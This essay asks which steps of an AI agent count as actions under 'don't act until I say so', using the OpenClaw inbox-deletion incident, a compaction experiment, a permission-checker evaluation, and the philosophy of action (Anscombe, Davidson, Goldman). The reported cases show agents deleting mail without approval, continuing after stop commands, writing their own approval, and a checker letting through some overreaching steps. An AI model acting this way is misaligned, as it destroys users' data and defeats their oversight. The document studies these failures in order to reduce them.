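# Which steps of an AI agent count as actions needing approval

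## What "don't act until I say so" leaves open

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works through a task in a loop. The model requests a step, such as a mailbox search. Other software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. Agents now sort mail, file documents and rewrite software, sometimes for hours, and users often tell them not to act without approval. That instruction does not specify which of the agent's steps count as actions. The companies that build agents have not settled on an answer, and neither have philosophers, who have long argued over what makes something one action.

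In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave such an instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose website lists "Clears your inbox" first among its services (Fortune, 2026). In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to a blog, Yue described asking it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began to trash and archive mail in bulk. Yue sent it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", a minute apart. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes.

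Accounts differ on how much mail the agent removed. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent told Yue afterwards that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. The smaller figure fits Yue's screenshot better, because a comment there describes one of the commands as covering only mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

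Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a session nears that limit, the agent replaces the earlier conversation with a short summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that the summary left out her instruction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is poor evidence against her account, because her question restated the rule, so the model would have had access to it whether or not the summary had kept it.

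An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes her explanation more credible. The researchers gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but "don't act until I tell you to". A scripted user then said only things like "keep going" and never authorised anything. The researchers ran 20 sessions to the point of compaction, then continued each in five ways, for 100 continuations. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had dropped the rule and in 2 of the 25 where the rule survived. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which was fairly weak by late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to the best agents. Stronger agents also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a 2026 study of long tasks, found about one of three user rules missing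 after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

Trashing hundreds of messages breaks Yue's instruction on any reading of "action", so her case shows how people word such instructions but isn't evidence that an agent misread a verb. In office English, "don't action" most naturally means "don't carry out the suggestions", which in her message were about archiving and deleting. In the post that drew close to 10 million views, Yue shortened this to "confirm before acting", which doesn't specify which steps count as acting.

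### Three different failures

In Yue's account, the agent lost the instruction, a problem engineers can address without deciding what "act" means. Wang and colleagues had a small second model copy each standing rule from the user's messages into a separate list, which they attached to the summary. More than 90 per cent of the rules then survived, against 17 per cent on average under ordinary compaction. In the glossary for its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may disappear after compaction, whereas the agent re-reads the project's main instruction file.

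An agent can also keep the rule in view and take a step to be no action. It treats the step as looking, or preparing, or making a note. The inbox experiment contains a possible instance that nobody scored. The tools for listing and reading mail marked every message they returned as read, so the agent was changing the mailbox all through the period in which it committed no recorded violation. Wang and colleagues counted only deletions, a reasonable choice for a study of deletions. But a user who relies on unread marks to see what still needs an answer would have lost them under an instruction not to act. (The deletion tool, for its part, moved mail to the trash. Some people would call that moving.)

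The remaining failure is to recognize that a step is an action but wrongly assume it has already been approved. The agent, or a program standing in for the user, reads permission into words that didn't cover the step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

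Anthropic's auto mode is meant to catch such steps with a permission checker, in this case a second model that allows or blocks steps in the user's place. Of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during people's actual work, the checker let through 17 per cent, or about nine, which is a small number of cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent.

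In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the rule straight after compaction, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote an approval-like statement itself and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight messages. Not waiting for the reply looks like a more basic failure than misreading "act" or being mistaken about consent.

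Better memory would not help an agent that doesn't think a step is an action, or that thinks it already has approval. These failures depend on what counts as an action and how much of an action a person has approved.

### Words for what an agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. To change anything, it must write a request in a set format, such as a request to move a file to another folder, and a program outside the model must carry it out. Each such request is a tool call. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and can stop them. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka says the harness also manages the model's context and prompts.

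An approval gate holds a step until a person or a permission checker allows it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products. All had some form of human control, and 15 had approval of individual steps. The inbox experiment had no gate, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard, and the deletion tool ran whenever the model called it.

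Just after Yue's posts, release notes from OpenClaw (2026) listed new phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Software can match those exact words without anyone deciding what "do" covers. To enforce "don't act until I say so", someone must first decide which tool calls count as acting.

The AI industry's terms help only a little in deciding which steps need approval. Anthropic's glossary defines a tool as "an action Claude can take" and gives reading a file as its first example. If every tool call is an action, an agent told not to act isn't allowed even to open the folder it has to report on, and hardly any user means that.

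Programmers have a narrower term, side effect, for any change software makes beyond returning its result. Opening a message returns the text, and marking it as read is a side effect. The term can mislead because in ordinary speech it suggests something minor or unwanted. A deletion tool may return only a line reporting success, and then the deletion itself is the side effect.

Philosophers distinguish between act types and act tokens. An act type is a kind of action, such as deleting a file. An act token is a single instance of that type, performed by one agent at a particular time, such as deleting this file at 6:04. Instructions mostly name types. A user who says "don't delete anything" usually has no particular deletion in mind, so the agent or the harness must work out which later acts belong to the forbidden type.

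That is difficult because one event can have several true descriptions. When an agent moves a file, a witness might truthfully report that it moved a file, filed a contract, or replaced last year's version. The choice of description can matter a good deal for approval, because people agree to what they have heard described. Someone who agrees to "file the contract" may not know that doing so will remove an older document. Descriptions of what happened to Yue's mail also varied. The press called it deleting, the agent called it trashing and archiving, and a comment on one of the commands used the phrase "nuclear option".

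### The contract folder

The following case is invented and meant to be ordinary. A user who handles contracts tells an agent, "Go through the contract folder and my mail about it, suggest what to tidy, and don't act until I say so." The user then leaves the desk, and the agent takes seven steps before anyone says anything more.

1. It opens an unread message, which marks the message as read.
2. It writes a plan in its own notes.
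3. It saves a draft reply in a mailbox that the user shares with a colleague.
4. It creates a folder called "signed".
5. It moves contract.pdf into an older "signed" folder in the archive, overwriting a file of the same name.
6. It puts three messages in the trash, which empties after 30 days.
7. It permanently deletes a duplicate.

The number of actions here depends on how you count, and the numbered steps are only one convenient way to tell the story. Someone who counts tool calls, leaving out searches and listings, gets seven if the mail program can trash three messages at once and nine if it has to trash them one at a time. Someone who counts changes gets ten: the unread mark, the notes, the draft, the new folder, the contract's new location, the older file it replaced, the three messages and the duplicate. A colleague who asks what the agent did all morning might be told of just one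 action, tidying up the contracts. Anthropic's permission checker treats a chain of commands on one line as a single action, so if the agent typed steps 4, 5 and 7 together, the checker would count them as one.

The instruction also leaves open which steps the user meant. The request to go through the mail seems to allow the agent to open it, but it is unclear whether it also allows the agent to clear the unread mark. Writing the plan in the notes changes a file, though only the agent uses that file. Nobody has received the draft reply, but the colleague can read it and could mistake it for finished and send it. The new folder is empty and easy to remove, but creating it is part of the tidying that the user wanted to hear about first.

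The later steps raise harder questions. Moving contract.pdf back to where it was would not restore the file it replaced. The three messages are kept for 30 days and then disappear without any further step by the agent, so it is unclear whether the agent deleted them and, if it did, on which day. The duplicate is permanently gone, but if it really was a duplicate, its full text still exists in the other copy.

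Suppose now that the agent had stopped after writing its plan, which included the line "file the signed contract in the archive", and the user had replied "yes, go ahead". The user may never have thought about the older file that the contract would overwrite. Whether the approval covers overwriting that file depends partly on whether moving the contract and overwriting the file are one action or two. Some philosophers count one act under two descriptions, and others count two acts. Agent products also differ over which steps they stop to ask about.

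## One act under many descriptions

Philosophers who hold the coarse-grained view would count moving contract.pdf and overwriting the older file as a single act. The view goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household. Anscombe asked whether he is performing four actions or only one.

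Anscombe answered that the man performs only one action. Moving his arm up and down with his fingers round the handle is, "in these circumstances", also operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. If the water had been clean, the same movement would have been a household chore. In *Actions and Other Events* (1989), Karl Pfeifer asks whether each description has its own action or one action can fit all four.

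Anscombe also found an order among the descriptions. If the man is asked why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping. If he is asked why he is pumping, he will say that he is replenishing the supply, and if he is honest, his next answer will mention the poison. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives his intention in doing what he was just asked about. Other true descriptions never come up. For example, he may be making the pump click out a rhythm, but he isn't pumping for that purpose. Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He does not give poisoning as a reason for pumping, so by her test he has not admitted to poisoning anyone intentionally, though she went on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by stating them.

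Pfeifer admits that it is hard to find an argument for the one-act answer in Anscombe's book, and notes that Julia Annas takes Anscombe to have claimed something weaker than identity. Most of the arguments come from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose earliest paper dates from 1963. In that paper, Davidson gives an example in which he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He wrote that he "need not have done four things, but only one".

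"Agency", a paper of 1971, adds a test for whether an event is an action. An event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose Davidson spills his coffee. If he means to spill it, the spill is his action. If he means to empty the cup but thinks it holds tea, he doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but the spill is still his action because he is intentionally emptying the cup. If you jog his hand, the spill is not his action, because it isn't something he does intentionally under any description.

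### The accordion effect

In a paper that Davidson quotes, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of Jones, who turns a key and opens a door, which startles Smith and kills him. We can say that Jones turned the key, opened the door, startled Smith or killed Smith. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze an action down to a bare movement or stretch it to include its results.

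Davidson kept Feinberg's term "accordion effect" but thought that only the description of an action expands to include its effects, not the action itself. If the action expanded, it would last longer than the movement it began with, and events of different lengths can't be the same event. Similarly, calling a woman a senator's grandmother mentions the senator without making the senator part of the woman.

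The effect applies only if the person did something intentionally. A naval officer who presses a button to summon tea, and fires a torpedo instead, has sunk the Bismarck, but an officer thrown against the same button by a wave has not. The effect also doesn't extend to objects. When Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones broke the window, but we don't say that the bat did. The effect may also not apply when another person makes a choice along the way. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we don't conclude that Jones shot Clifford. By the same reasoning, if the user's colleague finds the draft reply from step 3 and sends it, the agent has not sent it, although it may share the blame.

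### Why count one act

Davidson's most direct argument is that an agent may have nothing left to do after moving her body. A queen moves her hand so that poison runs from a vial into the king's ear, and the king dies. Once she has moved her hand, Davidson wrote, "She has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its." If killing the king were a separate act, the movement couldn't have caused it, because the queen would then have caused herself to kill him, and she had nothing further to do.

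He then connected the two descriptions in three steps. The queen's hand movement was an act that caused the king's death. Doing something that causes a death is causing that death. Causing a person's death, at least in a case like this one, is killing that person. So the queen's killing of the king was the movement of her hand.

Hardly anyone disputes the point about effort. Kit Fine, who rejects the coarse-grained view, agrees in *Acts and Embodiment* (2022) that once Smith has shot Jones, Smith need do nothing more to kill him. Fine disputes the inference that there is no further act, but he accepts that a theory with several acts must explain how the agent performs them all with the effort of one.

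People also put the economy argument as a complaint about the number of acts. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout, distinguishes two versions. The weaker one is that the rival theory posits things that don't exist, but both sides agree that there was a flipping of the switch and a turning on of the light. The stronger one is that nobody performs a very large number of actions just by flipping a switch. It does sound odd to say that someone does, though common sense may be a poor guide to how many acts there are. Treating the flipping and the turning on as one act also explains, without further assumptions, why they are so closely connected.

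A different argument starts from grammar. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight, then Jones buttered the toast. This follows from the form of the sentence alone. But the usual logical notation doesn't show why it follows, because it treats the long sentence as a relation among five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and the short one as a relation between two. Reading the short sentence as having unfilled blanks for place, instrument and time doesn't help, since there seems to be no limit to the blanks a verb would need. Davidson's example is a shark that eats a man named Danny bite by bite, where a speaker could add a phrase for every bite.

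His remedy was to give every verb of action a hidden place for an event. The long sentence becomes:

∃x (Buttered(Jones, the toast, x) & In(the bathroom, x) & With(a knife, x) & At(midnight, x))

"Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight" means that there was an event that was a buttering of the toast by Jones, and it was in the bathroom, and it was done with a knife, and it was at midnight. We can drop any clause from a true series joined by "and", and what remains will still be true, so it follows that Jones buttered the toast. This analysis requires us to accept that events are things, and that we can keep adding descriptions of them, just as we can describe a house as downtown and add that it has four bedrooms.

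This argument strongly supports the existence of events, but it gives less support to the coarse-grained view. It covers descriptions that add detail to the same verb, and Davidson says that logic alone doesn't decide the more interesting cases, such as whether a poisoning is a killing. The analysis also doesn't fit some adverbs easily. If Susan swims across the Channel in fifteen hours, that is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. If the crossing and the swim are one event, that event seems to be both slow and not slow. Davidson compares "slow" to "short", which can describe a man who is tall for a man but short for a basketball player. Similarly, an agent's step might be a minor piece of filing and a major loss of records.

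Davidson's example of an excuse is closer to the contract folder case. Someone shoots a person and pleads, "I didn't know it was loaded." The shooter is accused of shooting the victim, which is deplorable, and admits to pointing the gun and pulling the trigger, which is excusable. The excuse is that the shooter did not know these were the same act. Davidson thinks we can make sense of this only if they really were the same act. In another of his examples, Cedric burns a scrap of paper without knowing that it is a valuable document. Burning the scrap is burning the document because the scrap is the document. Step 5 is more like the shooting, since contract.pdf and the file it replaces are two files, and only cause and effect connects moving one with destroying the other.

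Someone who thinks Cedric performed several acts can also explain these excuses, by saying that he did one thing knowingly and, by doing it, did another unknowingly. So the excuses are consistent with the coarse-grained view but don't prove it.

Davidson wanted a general test as well, and in 1969 he proposed that events are identical exactly when they have the same causes and the same effects. Opponents turned the test against him. In Pfeifer's version of their objection, Donald's pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that Donald's killing Alvin caused the gun to fire. A defender can reply, as *Act individuation and basic acts* suggests, that the sentence is odd but true, because the killing consisted in pulling the trigger. The test had a worse problem. Causes and effects are themselves events, so anyone who applies it must already know which events are the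 same. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that it was circular, and Davidson came to agree. (Other objections, from the one-way character of "by" and from the time at which a killing happens, have produced rival theories.)

### Why "intentional" depends on the description

Leibniz's law says that if two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name should be true under the other. This seems to refute the coarse-grained view. Davidson flipped the switch intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally, so by that law the flipping and the alerting can't have been the same act.

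On Davidson's account, calling an act intentional relates a description of it to what the agent believed and wanted, so the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The word therefore doesn't sort acts into two classes. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, even though they are the same man and there is only one killing. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally strikes a person and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. Words like "intentional" are description-sensitive, or "intensional" with an "s". Davidson suggested that the underlying form is "It was intentional of x that p", where p is a whole sentence about what x did.

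An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so whether it is an action does not depend on which description we use. Alerting the prowler is therefore an action, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which was intentional.

Fine objects that "intentional" doesn't behave like other description-sensitive words, which generally allow two readings. Suppose the police are looking for a murderer who, unknown to them, is the mayor. The more natural reading of "The police are looking for the mayor" is false, because they don't think of the person they want as the mayor. The other reading is true, because the person they want is in fact the mayor.

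Suppose that Smith fires a gun on purpose and kills Jones without meaning to. "Smith's act of killing Jones was intentional" is false. On the coarse-grained view, the killing was also a shooting, and Smith meant to shoot, so the sentence should also have a true reading, but Fine finds none. By contrast, "The act I was talking about was intentional" can only be about the act itself, and nobody takes it to mean that Smith intended to do something I was talking about.

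Fine concludes that "the act I was talking about" describes an act, whereas "the act of killing" defines it by stating which act it is. If so, the best explanation of why the shooting was intentional and the killing was not is that they were different acts. Fine also argues that Smith's act of singing loudly is intentional only if Smith meant to sing loudly, but Smith's loud act of singing can be intentional even if the loudness was an accident. If Fine is right, Davidson was wrong to treat adverbs as adjectives that describe an event.

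A defender of the view that there is only one act can use Davidson's earlier proposal that "intentional" applies to a whole sentence about what someone did. If so, a listener can get that sentence, "Smith killed Jones", directly from the phrase "Smith's act of killing Jones". The phrase "the act I was talking about" contains no such sentence, so the listener has to look elsewhere for a description under which Smith meant to do it. The contrast would then come from the wording of the two phrases, and one act would be enough to explain it. The philosopher Hornsby also helps by distinguishing Mary's one action from the different things she did, such as flip the switch and turn on the light. "Smith's act of killing" may pick out a thing Smith did, and one action can involve several such things.

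This answer means giving up the comparison with "look for", which had made the reply to Leibniz's law seem easy, and accepting that people often use "act" for things done, of which there are many, while the theory uses it for events. Fine's objection therefore has some force, but it doesn't prove that there were two acts, and Fine doesn't offer it as a full defence of that conclusion.

### The overwritten contract

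In step 5 the agent sends one request, to move contract.pdf, and the older file of the same name disappears. People, Davidson wrote, never do more than move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". For a software agent, the tool call takes the place of the bodily movement. Once the agent has made the call it has nothing further to do, so the tool call, the move and the overwriting are one act. (Davidson's test also requires an intention, and people disagree about whether software has any. To apply the view here, it is enough that the agent made the call in order to file the contract.)

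The overwriting was therefore an action. An agent that reported "I only moved a file, and the other one was lost" would be describing its act narrowly, but that would not make the loss something that merely happened.

On this view, the number of acts changes with the number of tool calls, as in the earlier counts of the seven steps. If a policy required one approval per act, the number of approvals would therefore depend on how the agent or a programmer had bundled the commands.

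The view gives no single answer to whether step 5 is the action the user told the agent to ask about. Described as "moving a file", it may look like routine tidying, but described as "destroying last year's contract", it is something almost any user would want to hear about first. Courts face a similar problem. Monroe Beardsley, whom Pfeifer quotes, discussed a woman who shot her boyfriend and received separate sentences for possessing a deadly weapon and for possessing it with intent to injure. He asked how these could be two crimes if they were not two actions. A coarse-grained theorist can reply that the law defines crimes by description, so one act can be two offences. Likewise, one tool call can carry out the instruction "file the contract" and violate the instruction "don't delete anything".

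The word "act" in "Don't act until I say so" fits every tool call, so the instruction needs a further rule about which descriptions of a call matter. The rule can't include every true description, because Davidson saw no clear limit to how far an act's description can expand to include its effects. For example, step 5 may also be described as adding a line to a log and changing the date on a folder.

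A rule by tool classifies a step by the command the agent used, so step 5 counts as a move, and a list that names only deletion commands lets it through. A rule by purpose follows Anscombe's series of answers to "Why?". The agent moved the file in order to file the contract, and filed the contract in order to tidy up. The overwriting isn't part of that series, so the rule misses it. It would miss it even if the agent had seen the older file in a listing and gone ahead anyway, like the man who was only doing his job. A rule by effect covers certain named results, such as the loss of a file's contents, and would catch step 5. But somebody has to decide which results to name and which to leave out, such as the log entry and the folder's date.

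## Many acts, each done by doing another

The fine-grained view counts moving contract.pdf and overwriting the older file as two acts. Its best-known defence is *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who began with the idea that an act type is a property. He argued that buying a Jaguar is a property John can have at a certain time, just as owning one is, though people usually think of properties as lasting features, such as being six feet tall. For Goldman, an act token is one agent's having, or "exemplifying", such a property at a time.

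Pfeifer sets out the test that Goldman drew from this. There is one act if the agent, the property and the time all match, and otherwise there are two. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since some switches control nothing and some lights respond to a voice. So John's flipping the switch and his turning on the light are two acts, even if he moved a finger only once. Moving a file and overwriting a file are also different properties, because most moves overwrite nothing.

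A coarse-grained theorist can agree that the properties differ and say that one act has both, just as one sheet of paper can be white and square. Goldman replied in *Action and Crime* (1994) that an act is like the sheet's whiteness, which is distinct from its squareness, and not like the sheet itself. This reply clarifies his view but doesn't show that it is true. To show that, he needed cases in which the supposedly single act would have to differ from itself, and his best-known argument concerns the word "by".

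### What "by" reports

John alerted a burglar by turning on a floodlight, and he turned on the floodlight by flipping a switch. Goldman called the connection between such acts the by-relation. It is asymmetric, so John did not flip the switch by turning on the floodlight. It is irreflexive, so nobody turns on a light by turning on that light. It is transitive, so John alerted the burglar by flipping the switch.

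Unlike the relation that "by" reports, identity holds in both directions, and everything is identical to itself. So "by" can't report identity. Goldman went further and argued that acts joined by "by" can't be identical. Suppose John alerted the burglar by turning on the floodlight. If his alerting the burglar were identical to his moving his finger, then by Leibniz's law he would also have moved his finger by turning on the floodlight, which he didn't.

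The usual coarse-grained reply is that "by" orders descriptions, not acts. John did one thing, and as a result the light came on and then the burglar noticed. The descriptions have an order because "alerting the burglar" refers to a later effect than "turning on the floodlight" does.

This works well for the burglar but less well for chess. Jasper checkmates his opponent by moving his queen. The move counts as checkmate under the rules as soon as he makes it, so the checkmate isn't a later effect. A coarse-grained theorist can say that rules, rather than effects, sometimes order the descriptions. But the theory then needs an order among descriptions about as elaborate as the one Goldman finds among acts, so it is less simple than it first seemed.

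The reply also requires "by" to be sensitive to how we describe an act, as "intentional" seems to be. In an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a pianist plays a C-major chord by playing C, E and G together, but does not play those notes by playing the chord. Yet playing the chord and playing the three notes together seem to be the same act. If they are, whether a "by" sentence is true depends on the description we use. Goldman answered that they are distinct acts, and that the notes make up the chord as marble makes up a statue. Someone who doesn't already hold the fine-grained view has little reason to accept that answer, so Ginet's example counts in favour of the coarse-grained reply.

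Pfeifer disputes the claim that if you do one thing by doing another, you can't also do the second by doing the first. A driver secretly working for the police wants to press a hidden button above the car window, but his two passengers are suspicious and watching him. He signals for a turn so that he has an excuse to raise his arm. An officer who sees this might say that he raised his arm by signalling, although he also signalled by raising his arm. On Goldman's theory, each act would then give rise to the other, and so to itself. But the officer seems to be using "by" in a second sense, because the signal was the driver's pretext for raising his arm, not his method of raising it.

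A stronger argument against the coarse-grained view, which Goldman took from the philosopher Terence Parsons, uses Davidson's own analysis of adverbs. John alerted the burglar with the floodlight, but he did not flip the switch with the floodlight. On Davidson's analysis, "with the floodlight" describes the event, so if the alerting and the flipping are one event, John also flipped the switch with the floodlight. A coarse-grained theorist can answer that the phrase describes how the effect came about rather than the act. That is plausible, but it means that Davidson's explanation of why we can drop "with a knife" from a sentence doesn't cover every "with" phrase.

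Goldman also strengthened the objection from effects. Defenders of the one-act view had replied that some causal sentences sound odd but are true, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore had said that "the killing caused the death" sounds odd because it is repetitive. In Goldman's example, Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. If Ned performed only one act, then his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. That sentence sounds false but isn't repetitive, so defenders of the one-act view need another explanation of why it sounds false.

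### How one act generates another

Goldman still had to explain how John performs several acts with the effort of one. His answer was that one act "level-generates" another. In the definition that Löbner (2018), in *Cascades*, reproduces, act A generates act B if and only if these conditions hold:

1. A and B are different acts by the same agent, and they are not on the same level.
2. Neither act follows the other, neither is a temporal part of the other, and the agent does not do one while also doing the other.
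3. For some set of circumstances C:
   - A and C together entail B, but neither entails it alone.
   - Without doing A, the agent would not have done B.
   - Without C, the agent would have done A but not B.

Two acts are on the same level if the same acts generate them and they generate the same acts. If the tallest man in a room is also the wealthiest, hitting the tallest man and hitting the wealthiest man are on the same level. Neither generates the other, because one swing generates both.

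Condition 2 excludes acts in sequence, such as writing a letter and then posting it. It also excludes a single hammer stroke, which is only part of driving in a nail, and whistling while firing a gun, which are separate acts done at the same time. Condition 3 makes the surroundings matter. John alerts a burglar by flipping the switch only if the bulb works and a burglar is near enough to see the light.

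Goldman said that these chains start with basic acts. A basic act type is something that an agent in normal condition would do simply because it wanted to, without relying on any knowledge of causes or of which acts generate which. Bending a knee and shrugging are examples. *Act individuation and basic acts* explains that an act token is basic only if it belongs to such a type, is intentional, and does not come about through another intentional basic act. So raising your right arm is usually basic, but not if you lift it with your left hand.

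An AI agent has no limbs, and it may not have wants in Goldman's sense. The tool call is the most useful starting point for its acts because it is the earliest step the harness can stop. This is a practical choice, and a tool call may not meet Goldman's definition.

Goldman distinguished four kinds of generation. In causal generation, an act has an effect, and the further act is bringing about that effect. If you close a door and a fly stays outside as a result, you have kept the fly out by closing the door. Closing the door causes the fly to stay outside, but it doesn't cause your act of keeping it out. In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another, as when a driver signals a turn by holding an arm out the window.

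Simple generation needs only the right circumstances, not an effect or a rule. If George has jumped six feet and you jump six feet three inches, you have outjumped George. Augmentation generation adds detail to an act. John, tense just after a quarrel, answers the phone and says "hello" loudly. Goldman counted saying "hello" and saying it loudly as two acts because they have different causes. John's tension made him say it loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway.

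Augmentation fits the theory least well, because nobody says "hello" loudly by saying "hello". Saying "hello" loudly also entails saying "hello", whereas turning on a light doesn't entail flipping a switch. Löbner therefore separates augmentation from level-generation proper. A single link between acts may fit more than one of the other kinds.

### The act tree for step 5

Goldman drew an agent's acts as a tree growing up from a basic act. The tree below shows step 5 of the contract-folder example, with the starting point at the top instead. It assumes that the overwritten file was the firm's only signed copy of last year's contract, and that the firm forbids destroying signed contracts within seven years.

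```
calling the move tool
|
+-- causal --> moving contract.pdf
    |
    +-- conventional --> filing the contract
    |
    +-- simple --> overwriting last year's contract
        |
        +-- causal --> leaving the firm without its signed copy
        |
        +-- conventional --> breaking the retention rule
```

The tool call generates the move causally, because it makes another program change the file's location. The move generates the filing by convention, because the firm treats putting a contract in that folder as filing it. The move also generates the overwriting, by simple generation, because a file of that name was already there and that didn't stop the tool. The overwriting leaves the firm with no signed copy of last year's contract. It also breaks the retention rule, which forbids destroying that document.

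The tree splits at the move into one branch that leads to what the agent set out to do and another that leads to the losses. This is why a rule that selects actions by their purpose does not cover the overwriting. The tree is useful even to someone who thinks it shows six descriptions of one act.

It also shows what an agent would need to check before making the call. The move overwrites a file only if the folder already contains one called contract.pdf, which the agent can find out by listing the folder. The computer scientist Martha Pollack used level-generation in this way for planning programs. *Intentions in Means-End Planning* (Geib, 1992) explains that she defined an action's preconditions partly as the circumstances in which a program's steps would generate the desired result. Here the agent also needs to look for circumstances in which its step would generate a result that nobody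 wanted.

### Too many acts, or too few

Six acts for one tool call may already seem too many, and the tree could easily grow, since the agent also moved a PDF, moved it on a weekday and changed the date on a folder. Moore complained that Goldman's theory makes "even the laziest of us very busy". Goldman answered that being busy depends on effort and attention, not on how many acts a person performs. That is a good answer to the joke, but it doesn't reduce the number of acts.

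In Moore's better example, John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek. If kissing Mary, kissing her tenderly and kissing her on the cheek are different acts, John seems to have kissed her several times. Goldman replied that there was only one kissing. There was also one kissing tenderly and one kissing on the cheek, but those belong to different act types, so they don't count as extra kissings.

This reply needs a limit on what makes a new type. If Mary is John's wife and Trudy's mother, John's "kissing his wife" and "kissing Trudy's mother" could again count as two kisses. Goldman suggested following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who held that different descriptions of the same person or thing do not make different events. On this view, overwriting "last year's contract" and overwriting "the old file" are the same act if both phrases refer to the same file.

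Goldman could also count acts the coarse-grained way when he needed to. Someone who throws one punch may commit both battery and aggravated battery, and courts don't want to punish both as if there had been two punches. Goldman proposed that the law's "same act" could mean everything that a single basic act generates. A fine-grained theorist who wants to count step 5 as one act can therefore count the whole tree of generated acts as one, instead of counting each act in it.

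The test of identity can also give too few acts. Suppose someone points with both hands at once. The agent, the property of pointing and the time are the same, so by this test there is only one act of pointing. Goldman suggested mentioning how the person points, but Pfeifer objects that this only adds new acts, such as pointing with the right hand, and doesn't turn the one act of pointing into two.

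Step 6 raises the same problem if the mail program puts all three messages in the trash at once. That counts as only one act of trashing a message, unless the types name the messages. Goldman has a similar problem with a gunman who kills two people with one bullet. He counts two offences, but his test gives two killings only if the types name the victims. The original test doesn't supply these names, though they are easy to add for contracts and emails, where each item has its own identity.

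### Trouble with the definition

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in 1979 that Goldman's definition of level-generation doesn't give the by-relation the logical properties it is meant to have. Other critics found pairs of acts that satisfy the definition but plainly shouldn't.

Suppose Ann turns on her reading lamp, and the wall switch is the only way to do so. Together, but not separately, these facts entail that she flipped the switch. If she hadn't turned on the lamp, she wouldn't have flipped the switch. If the switch hadn't been the only way, she would have turned on the lamp with a remote control instead. So the definition implies that turning on the lamp generated flipping the switch, which is backwards. Pollack's version has the same problem, because it requires only that anyone who does the first act in the given circumstances also does the second, and that the first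 act and the circumstances can each occur without the second.

Goldman had allowed in the 1970 book that his definition might be faulty. He wrote that people already have the idea of doing one thing by doing another, that they can pick out new cases after a few examples, and that the idea doesn't depend on any particular analysis succeeding. Answering Castañeda in 1979, he described the concepts involved as part of a psychological structure that explicit definitions alone may not capture. In 1994 he still held that there was a by-relation to analyse, but allowed that his own analysis may have had flaws.

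Löbner takes the psychological reading further, arguing that there is one doing, which people sort into many connected categories. This removes the worry about endless acts, since there may be endless ways to think of one event. But it gives up much of what Goldman originally claimed, because a coarse-grained theorist can agree that people have many ways of thinking about one act.

People can still use trees to describe what someone did if they rely on an intuitive idea of "by". That intuition is less helpful for writing a program to work out which acts a tool call would generate, because a program that applied the definition literally would sometimes get the order wrong, as it would with Ann's lamp.

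### Only causes make new acts

Monroe Beardsley proposed a compromise in *Actions and Events* (1975). He held that causal generation produces distinct acts but the other three kinds do not. On his view, flipping a switch and turning on a light are two acts. Moving a queen and giving checkmate are one act, as are saying "hello" and saying it loudly.

For Beardsley, events are identical if they have the same subject, place and time, and their descriptions come from the same "modification set". The descriptions in such a set add details to one basic description without introducing a new event. His example is reddening, reddening slowly and reddening in July.

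This reduces the six acts in the tree to three. The first is the tool call. The second is moving the file, which is also filing the contract, overwriting the old one and breaking the rule. The third is leaving the firm without its signed copy. This result seems fairly natural, but it depends on calling the link between moving and overwriting simple. Someone could instead say that the move caused the older file to disappear, and then the link would be causal and there would be four acts. The contract folder raised the question of whether moving and overwriting are one act, and the answer depends on how we classify a link that arguably fits both kinds.

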